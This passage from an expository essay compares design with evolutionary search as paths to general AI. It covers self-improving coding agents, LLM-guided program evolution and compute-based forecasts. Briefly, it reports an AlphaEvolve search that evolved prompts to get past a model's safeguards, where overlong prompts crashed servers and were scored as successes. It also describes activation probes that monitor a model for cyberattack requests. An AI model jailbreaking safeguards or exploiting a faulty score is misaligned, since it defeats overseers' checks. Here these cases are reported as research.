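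Researchers usually cannot prove that a change to an AI system will help. Even an apparently useful addition to a coding program, such as an extra tool for running tests, could make the program worse if its language model had learned to work with a different tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with an experiment, making the change and then testing whether the new version does better. Clune was one of the project's two senior researchers.

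The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. That code, often called the scaffold, gives the model its tools and instructions and determines what happens to its answers. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for displaying or replacing entire files.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyzes the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit code, because it could neither solve tasks nor produce descendants. Otherwise the new agent joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system tests promising agents on more tasks, up to 200 for the best.

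When choosing a parent, the system favours agents that score well and have few children so far, though every agent keeps some chance of being picked. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5/5, or 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.3, so the system is three times as likely to pick it.

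Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds for each of two benchmarks, producing one new agent per round. On SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On a set of 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score by three or four points, so it can't explain the gain on SWE-bench. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

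The improvements would be familiar to a human engineer. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace specific text instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best. The final agent's ancestors at rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

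Two further experiments tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents had been produced. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. The complete system outscored both versions on both benchmarks. This supports the idea that an agent better at coding is also better at improving its own code, an assumption the project depends on.

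Zhang and colleagues also put different language models into the finished scaffold. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19.0% for the first agent to 59.5% for the evolved one. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Engineers could therefore move an evolved scaffold to a model that had played no part in its evolution, contrary to what Jurvetson would have expected. The scaffold communicates with the model in ordinary language and commands, an interface that people had designed and both models had learned.

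The improvements transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the agent the search started from. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so a search on them was probably less likely to produce tools for finding and changing code in a large project.

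The system rewrote much less of itself than a Gödel machine would. The language model stayed frozen, and people set fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The search covered neither the network's architecture nor its learning rule, both of which are part of Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms.

### Successors in 2026

A newer system has surpassed the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* starts with an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The agent scored 50.8% on Polyglot before any self-modification, and evolving its scaffold raised the score to 93.3% without changing the model. Another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the same evolved scaffold.

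Two changes to the method came before this result. The first, from a system called HGM, is to choose parents by the combined record of each agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 7 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 13 of 40, while agent B solved 5 of 10 and its descendants solved 27 of 40. A did better by itself, but with descendants included, its record is 20 out of 50, compared with 32 out of 50 for B. HGM will therefore usually build on B, which seems easier to improve.

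The second change is to the evidence the agent sees before it edits itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM base each edit on a single failure. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's runs on two tasks, or two agents' runs on the same task. Suppose one failed task depended on the agent's code for searching, editing and testing, and another on its code for testing and memory. If the two failures have a common cause, it must be in the testing code. The comparison needs no extra test runs because the archive already holds the records.

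| System | What people designed | What the search chose | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Most of the program, the score and the search loop | One short function | Why the language model proposed it |
| AlphaEvolve | The starting program, the score and the loop | Potentially the whole program | The language model, and sometimes why the result works |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The first agent, the tests and the rule for choosing parents | The agent's tools and working methods | The frozen language model, which does most of the thinking |
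| *Mendel Gödel Machine* | The same, plus the kinds of comparison | The agent's tools and working methods | The frozen language model |

### Why these mixtures work

The changes a language model proposes are far better than random ones. When Schulte and colleagues tried random edits, only one harmless variant in 266 repaired a bug they had planted. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), a language model made 14 attempts to improve a program that fits circles into a square, and eight succeeded. The tasks differ, but the gap is very large. Searches have become much shorter because the model has learned from a great deal of human code. According to Smith, ShinkaEvolve, an open system, set records on several tasks with as few as 150 trials.

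The same training also helps to keep the programs readable, because a language model mostly proposes the kinds of program that people write, with named functions and comments. Flint expected tangled results because nearly all possible working programs are tangled, but the search mostly covers these tidier ones, even if the score doesn't reward clarity.

The score can still push programs out of that region. Bhan and colleagues published seven of their winning programs, and two do little more than print a finished grid. Anyone can read the code of those two, but it contains no method to learn from or use on another grid. Three of the others erase some marks at random and then put back as many as the rule allows, a method that might work elsewhere.

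Automatic scoring lets these systems try hundreds or thousands of programs without a person judging each one, as EURISKO's user had to. It also restricts them to problems whose solutions a program can score. A mathematician at Oxford told Scientific American that AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to a "narrow slice" of mathematical tasks. Mathematicians have since used it on a wide range of problems, but only ones whose solutions can be measured.

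Even then, somebody has to decide what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the results. Flint likewise noticed that his idea of the goal became clearer as he wrote his own program. The human part of the process is therefore more like design than the list of steps suggests.

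### When the score is noisy or wrong

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem with a less exact score. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers supplied a standard probe and let AlphaEvolve try about 2,500 others. On separate test data, the search closed about half the gap between the original probe's performance and the best performance the researchers thought possible. But the improvement was smaller than expected from the scores during the search.

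The researchers blame this partly on noise. Every probe starts training from random numbers, and some starts happen to give better results. Suppose that 2,500 probes were equally good, and that luck typically moved their measured error by 0.2 percentage points. The best of them would probably look about 0.7 points better than average by luck alone. A longer search finds more real improvements, but also more probes that only look better by luck. The researchers reduced the problem by training each probe from several starts.

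The researchers also designed probes by hand. The best two had weighted error rates of 2.50% and 2.64%, against 2.53% for the probe AlphaEvolve produced, and the differences were too small to be meaningful. So the search matched a team of specialists on their own problem.

The programs became harder to follow as the search went on. An early winner was a probe that the researchers could describe in a sentence. The final one used complicated gates and restrictions, and late programs had comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect that one of their own prompts was responsible, because it had asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. Such comments look like descriptions of the code but don't help anyone use it.

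In another experiment, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some of the winning prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted a missing reply as a success. The researchers corrected the score and say that such surprises were common.

A good final score also doesn't prove that the search produced it. Sander's circle-packing system cost $27.72 to run and broke ten records, which the keeper of the records has accepted. But Sander's results show that the starting program had already beaten all ten before the language model changed anything, so the records are weak evidence for evolution. The search then raised the total score over 12 problems from 59.39 to 59.98, or about 1%.

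Smith much more thoroughly tested *The Little Scientist*, a system that replaces evolutionary search with something closer to the scientific method. In each round, a language model states a hypothesis, predicts the score, changes the program, tests it and explains any difference between the predicted and actual scores. The task was to find short patterns in DNA to which particular proteins bind. The resulting program scored 0.842 against a standard tool's 0.803, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, and it ran 11 times as fast. The search took about 2,100 model calls. This figure isn't directly comparable with FunSearch's 2 million programs, because FunSearch was working on a different problem and each of Smith's calls could involve a lot of work.

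Smith then tested whether the scientific method had helped, using a plan registered in advance. The baseline gave the same language model 15 attempts, with no memory of earlier ones, and kept the best program. Its expected score on the practice problems was 0.846. The full method averaged only 0.794 after 15 rounds and used seven to eight times as much text. A much simpler loop, which showed the model only the problem, the means of testing and its last attempt, averaged 0.890.

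On a separate set of real DNA data, even that advantage disappeared. The best programs from the full method, the simple loop and the fresh starts scored 0.877, 0.874 and 0.876. In one run, the score on the real data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 as the program became better at the practice problems.

Smith concludes that language models "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights", and attributes their success to sampling and selection. That conclusion is too broad for an experiment with one model on one task. The result does show that a system can write hypotheses, run tests and succeed even if the hypotheses contributed nothing. Other systems that combine a language model with search need the same comparison with fresh starts, since a strong model may often succeed on its first few attempts.

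### Can search automate design?

In 2020, Flint proposed a different way to combine the two paths, which was to automate design itself. Search gets better as computers get cheaper, while design is limited by how fast people can think. In his proposal, a computer would produce each part together with a simple and accurate account of it. Researchers could modify machine learning to produce such accounts, or study human engineers and automate what they do. He thought factorization, or dividing a problem into parts, was the more mysterious half of the job.

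Language models, which are themselves products of search, now appear to do much of this. A model asked for a program will usually divide it into functions and describe each one. It can often separate the pieces of a long, tangled function, which is Flint's factorization. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) brings these descriptions into the search. Its system has the language model identify what is wrong with a program and state a new strategy before writing any code. It stores the strategy with the program and groups programs that use the same idea. When it draws ideas from elsewhere in the archive, it gives the model the descriptions and scores of two other programs but not their code. On four problems in computer systems, this improved results by an average of 20.6%.

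So descriptions can be useful to the search as well as to people. But the system selects programs by their scores and doesn't check that a program carries out the strategy its description gives, so a wrong description can survive if the code scores well.

One reader of Flint's essay objected that a designed artifact works because of its makers' account of it, while an artifact found by search works because it passed an evaluation. If a computer searches for an artifact and a helpful account together, the account still isn't why the artifact works, and relying on it might be just as unsafe. The reader admitted that the division is not clean, since engineers test what they design and may search among ideas without noticing. A language model's code is a similar mixture. The text looks the same whether the code follows from a correct account of the problem or the model produced code that passes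 the tests along with a plausible explanation.

Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this difficulty. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Suppose a language model writes a sorting program and a proof that the program sorts every list correctly. If Lean accepts the proof, the program meets Flint's demand for a sorter that never makes a mistake. The proven statement and the code together form an abstraction layer, because other people can rely on the statement without reading the proof, whether or not the model understood what it was doing.

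This also makes proof checking an unusually good filter for a search. If a set of tests wrongly passes one bad program in 1,000, a search that tries a million bad programs will let through about 1,000 of them. A sound proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, however long the search runs. But it doesn't measure how close a rejected proof came to being correct, so a blind search would get no help from it until it happened to write a complete proof, and would almost certainly never finish. A language model can use a checker because many of its proposals are already close to correct and the checker reports which step failed.

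This combination was already solving hard problems in 2024. In July, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The proof-checking software Lean checked every step, though people had first translated the problems into Lean's language by hand. Shirobokov and colleagues also used formal verification in their work on quantum algorithms.

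Even after a proof has been checked, people have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, a sorter that always returned an empty list would satisfy "the output is in order", because that statement doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. People may also want to understand the proof, but the checker accepts a thousand pages of cases as readily as a short, clear argument. In Flint's terms, the checker guarantees that an account is accurate but not that it is simple.

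Flint hoped that automated design would produce advanced AI systems that people could understand. So far, language models have mostly designed components around a trained network, such as an agent's tools or a probe that monitors the network. A person can read every line of an evolved coding agent's scaffold and still not know why the model inside it chose one repair over another. To design a general AI in Flint's sense, a language model would have to replace the trained network with parts that have accurate descriptions. Nobody yet knows how to specify what most of those parts should do in enough detail for a proof assistant to check them.

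## What each path implies for forecasts of general AI

Nobody can predict when researchers will work out what the parts of a general AI should do. Search seems easier to forecast because it uses computing power, which people can measure, and because evolution has already produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Several writers have therefore estimated how much computation evolution used and when computers could match it.

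### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly, and he thought animal minds should give engineers the same confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably do it too before long.

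*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. In the "argument from problem difficulty", the fact that a blind process produced intelligence suggests that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", engineers will repeat what evolution did, on computers fast enough to finish in a reasonable time.

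The first version of the argument covers both design and search, but it requires a reason to trust engineers' abilities, which evolution can't provide. Someone who already trusts those abilities enough doesn't need evolution as evidence. The second version applies only to evolutionary search and depends on how much computation that search requires. Both versions assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

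### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Jurvetson called evolution an existence proof, and Clune calls learning as much as possible the only approach we can be certain will work, because it already has. But it may have worked on Earth by luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it evolved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. The fact that intelligence evolved here therefore doesn't, by itself, distinguish the two cases. In the second case, rerunning evolution on a computer would almost certainly produce no intelligence.

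Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to guess how the coin landed.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so being in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. There are 100 times as many people after tails, which exactly cancels the first effect and returns the probability of heads to one half.

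Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10<sup>1000</sup>, because there would then be that many times more planets with people like us. This would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, which is a suspiciously strong result to get from reasoning alone. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives even a small chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to be certain that we live in one.

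Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer from our existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so we have to rely on the details of evolutionary history. Every step on the way to humans must have happened at least once among our ancestors, but it need not have happened in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a primitive nervous system to an animal that learns well.

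The evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems or the later step to human-level intelligence. According to Shulman and Bostrom, each evolved only once, though humans may have kept other species from reaching human-level intelligence. An octopus brain might also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human level.

Timing gives another clue. Suppose that evolution had to pass n "hard steps" in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing all n in time t is then proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Among planets that succeed at some point in a habitable period T, the share that have succeeded by time t is

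(t/T)<sup>n</sup>

Humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, with about a billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of planets where intelligence evolves would have produced it as early as Earth did, the same figure that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With 20 steps the share is about 1%, and with 100 it is two in ten billion. So there were probably not dozens of hard steps, and under the same model, at most one of them is likely to have come after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation puts no limit on how unlikely each step was. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from our late arrival that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable.

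Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still has perhaps moderate support. That seems right for the evolution from worms to apes, which is probably the part most relevant to AI.

### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of brains in one year. They assumed there are 10<sup>19</sup> insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly (10<sup>5</sup>), and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. That gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation must run a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to simulating 10<sup>34</sup> neurons at normal speed.

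The rest of the estimate depends on how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron, measured in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS. Models that lump neurons together take perhaps 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron, and the most detailed models take about 10<sup>10</sup>. Multiplying gives a range from 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The paper gives 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. Its upper end matches the stated inputs, but its lower end is too low by a factor of 1,000, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

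The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the computers were far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, computers would need about 100 years to reach 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS, 120 years to reach 10<sup>34</sup> and nearly 190 years to reach 10<sup>44</sup>.

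These figures are rates, so they are not directly comparable with the total computation used to train a model. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a computer running at 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

That is close to the best-known estimate of the total. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that the typical animal over evolutionary history was about as simple as a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. With 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at any time, for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is

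10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

Cotra called this the evolution anchor. The two estimates count different animals, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but each relies on guesses that could be off by several orders of magnitude.

### The cost of a world

Both totals cover only brains, but a simulation also has to compute the animals' environment. Sempere (2022) objected to this omission in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the published guesses at the environment's compute. Sempere's range from about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> to at least 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which is negligible beside 10<sup>41</sup>. Another writer's guess, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and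 Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to narrow this range and gave up, partly because nobody knows how crude a simulated environment could be and still produce intelligence.

The molecular figure is surely too pessimistic. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature, since a designer could build one that rewards reasoning far more directly. But Clune's group found that an environment that rewards the right things was the hardest thing to generate automatically.

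Other estimates start from energy. One calculation assumed that all the sunlight reaching Earth powered computation at the highest efficiency that physics allows, which gives a ceiling of 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that efficiency with that of a human body and got 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, slightly below Cotra's figure.

The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in 2014 that artificially evolving anything as complex as a human would take a prohibitive amount of energy. He based this on the energy used by natural evolution, and stressed that the total must include the many other species that evolved alongside humans. A rough calculation with current hardware supports him. An AI chip performs about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, so a run of 10<sup>41</sup> operations would take 10<sup>29</sup> joules. The world generates about 10<sup>20</sup> joules of electricity a year,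 so this would take a billion years of global output.

### How AI developers avoided the cost

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is at least 15 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor.

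| What is being counted | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to about 32 (Cotra) | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training most Claude models of 2026 (Kaplan) | Under 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Evolution, from the energy available (Ahuja and Schmidt) | At most 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Evolution, counting nematodes (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Evolution, counting neurons (Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected) | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

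Part of the explanation is that evolution was not directed at intelligence. Nearly all of Cotra's total comes from the ordinary activity of worms. Selection also acted on many traits besides brains, such as resistance to parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to avoid much of this waste, but could not say whether that would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

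Gradient descent is a more efficient search than natural selection. Selection acts on little more than how many offspring an animal leaves in its whole life, whereas one backward pass through a network gives a separate correction for every parameter. People also designed attention and the learning rule, so the search didn't have to discover them.

The largest reduction in computation may come from the data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Much of that data is text that people wrote over thousands of years of culture, using brains that evolution had already produced. A person who starts with an evolved brain and a library needs only about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to grow up and become an expert, and a language model also starts with the library, though without the evolved brain.

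Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributes. The comparison also somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because the evolutionary total includes every failure, whereas 10<sup>26</sup> covers one successful training run and none of the experiments before it. The models also don't yet meet the standard of matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. But even if the experiments and the remaining progress took a thousand times as much computation as the training run, the evolutionary total would still be 12 orders of magnitude larger.

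The argument from evolutionary algorithms was a poor guide, because the computers it depended on were never built and developers got close to general AI without them. The argument from problem difficulty has done better, since engineers did find another method, but that method relied on products of evolution in a way that neither version of the argument mentions.

### Chaitin's count of steps

In *Proving Darwin* (2012), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin offered an exact answer, for a toy world, to how much search is saved by replacing blind variation with understanding. An organism in this world is a computer program that outputs a single whole number and stops. Its fitness is that number, and the goal is the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output.

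Chaitin compared three ways of getting there:

| Method | Steps needed | Steps when N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which tries programs without building on earlier successes | About 2<sup>N</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Cumulative evolution, which mutates the best program so far at random | Between N<sup>2</sup> and N<sup>3</sup> | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Intelligent design, which picks the best mutation every time | About N | 100 |

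The proof relies on a particular number whose first N binary digits are enough to work out the goal. A designer who always knows the right mutation gets one more digit at each step, and so needs N steps. Random evolution takes somewhat more than N steps to hit on the mutation that supplies the next digit, so getting all N digits takes somewhat more than N × N steps.

In this world, design outperforms evolution by a large factor, but evolution outperforms exhaustive search by a vastly larger one. Keeping partial successes therefore matters more than knowing what to try next. This fits the experiments in which digital organisms evolved a complex function only when simpler functions also earned a reward.

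The model is almost useless for predicting dates, though. Some mutated programs run forever, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so Chaitin gives his world an oracle, an imaginary device that can. He counts every step equally, even if the program involved would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Mutations can rewrite the whole organism at once, which avoids the problem of needing several matching edits to occur together. There is only one organism, with no rivals and no changing environment. Most importantly for the comparison, the designer in the model already knows the best mutation, so the model leaves out the work of finding it, which takes real designers most of their time.

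### The record of forecasts from computation

Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six anchors, including evolution, to estimate the computation needed to train it with the methods of 2020. The anchor based on learning as efficiently as a child gave a central estimate of about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Three anchors that scaled up ordinary neural networks ranged from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup>, depending on how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. The evolution anchor was the highest, and Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that the true requirement was higher.

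She then projected spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when the required computation would become affordable. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that the method was sound but one input was badly wrong. The relevant quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, with efficiency improving by only about 30% a year. According to later data, it grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and efficiency 3.0-fold. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup>, but Cotra's report has 10<sup>41</sup>.)

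Effective compute takes almost 22 years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude if it multiplies by 3.6 each year, and less than 12 years if it multiplies by 10.7. When one analyst put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, the central date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of efficiency mostly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main input. One critic noticed this weakness at the time. Another, Yudkowsky, distrusted the whole approach and expected some new method to overtake it. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such method has appeared, but credits him for arguing that general AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, whether through existing methods or new ones.

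The mistaken input was algorithmic efficiency, which improves when people, and now AI systems, think of better ways to train networks. A forecast of search therefore includes a forecast of design, which was the hard part. Kaplan gives algorithmic progress even more weight, writing that it has dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have usually been too high.

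The same progress also lowers the requirement over time. If efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, it rose by a factor of 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would then be equivalent to one of about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 2020, which is about seven times the central estimate from the anchor based on a child's learning.

### A curve that bent

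OpenAI gave forecasters new data in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

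A forecaster who had extended the trend line in January would have been badly wrong by autumn. Whether the new trend is safer to extend depends on why progress sped up. One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, prefers a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. In that case, the rapid progress should end once the backlog of research is used up.

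Simple arithmetic doesn't rule this out. Two lost years at the old rate would give a fall of only 0.044, compared with 0.117 for nine months at the new rate. But the old rate includes the years when progress stalled, so the backlog was probably larger than 0.044. Several more models would help settle this.

Other measures also show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures of capability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Loss largely fails to capture this kind of progress, because it comes from reinforcement learning later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on an index of capability.

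Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to general AI. Even a perfectly smooth loss curve would therefore not show where general AI begins. The evolution anchor was an attempt to estimate that point independently of the curve, and its estimate was at least 12 orders of magnitude too high.

### Forecasting an insight

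Design by hand has no comparable curve. Its main resource is skilled labour, which can be counted, but it is hard to tell from the count how much work is left. Doug Lenat's 1986 forecast of the labour that Cyc would need turned out about right, but Cyc didn't become a general AI. John Laird can say that Soar lacks something essential, but he can't say how many pieces are missing.

The modern version of the manual path has the same problem. Clune's list of building blocks can't show how many more are essential, because it contains only blocks that people have already thought of. If researchers completed the list, combining the blocks might become an ordinary engineering project with a budget and a schedule. Until then, a date for the manual path is mostly a guess about when researchers will think of the missing blocks.

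People can plot the record of past discoveries. METR's *Notes* describes an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for signs that language models had sped up discovery. Such records could show that ideas are arriving faster, but not how many more ideas general AI needs.

The difference between design and evolutionary search may be shrinking, because AI systems now produce some of the ideas used in design. According to Lorica's summary, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If developers can get more insights by running more AI systems, progress in design will depend partly on computing power. Forecasters could then extrapolate that progress roughly, as they do for evolutionary search, but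 the trend could change in either case.

### Whether general AI could arrive suddenly

Clune thinks that an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn its own architecture, learning rule and training tasks, could succeed with little warning. Researchers might run such algorithms for years with few interesting results before someone combines the right ingredients and starts an open-ended process that keeps producing more capable agents. That person might not realise what they had done until afterwards. Since this would take no more computation than earlier attempts, forecasters could not predict it from trends in computing power.

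Clune considers this possible but unlikely to happen soon, and he expects signs of progress first. Results since then mostly support his expectations about timing. Neither POET, with its evolving obstacle courses, nor the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its own coding tools, set off such a process. But both left out most of what he thinks is necessary, so they are weak evidence about what a complete system would do.

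Deep learning has also improved fairly steadily so far. Astral Codex Ten counts only two sharp bends before 2026, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster, and one around 2024, when models began to use more computation for each answer. Even the 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss was a change of speed over months rather than a sudden jump.

Clune bets that an AI-generating algorithm will produce general AI before the manual path does, though he is very uncertain. Such an algorithm can use as much computation as people can give it. Like Sutton, he expects learned systems to keep replacing hand-made ones. A small team can start work on an AI-generating algorithm immediately, whereas the manual path eventually needs a huge project to put the pieces together. He also guesses that an AI-generating algorithm needs fewer building blocks than the manual path.

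His main doubt is about computation. The manual path uses it more efficiently, and an AI-generating algorithm needs more than exists today. He says he would be much more confident if vastly more became available tomorrow. He hopes researchers can copy the essential features of evolution without simulating all of it, which would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but he has no estimate of how many.

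By December 2026 neither side had won the bet, and the leading systems don't fit either description well. People chose their architectures and learning rules, as on the manual path, but didn't assemble dozens of separate modules. The systems learned most of their abilities through gradient descent, but from human text that no algorithm had to generate. Clune suggested in 2019 that access to the internet could speed up the generation of training tasks, but he treated it as an aid to an AI-generating algorithm. Developers have since got most of the way to general AI by using human text directly.

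## What each path implies for predicting behaviour and for safety

The makers of a general AI will need some idea of how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Defenders of design think understanding the system's parts matters most for predicting this behaviour.

Testing alone gives weak assurance about rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's equipment less than once in a billion flight hours. To establish that by testing, engineers would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. Even then, the result would cover only conditions like those in the tests. So engineers also reason from the parts, just as a programmer can explain why merge sort works on lists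 nobody has tried. If every part meets its specification, and parts that meet those specifications can't combine to do harm, then the system is safe in untested cases too.

### What a designer can predict

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose software recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The software never sees an applicant's race, yet it accepts white applicants and rejects equally qualified black ones. Nobody may be able to find out why if the software is a complicated neural network or an evolved program, but if it is a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that it penalises people who once lived in poor neighbourhoods.

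Computers usually learn decision trees from data, so decision trees support the case for readable structure more than the case for human authorship. But MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes a researcher's finding that readable methods, such as decision trees and rule systems, usually predict less well than less readable ones.

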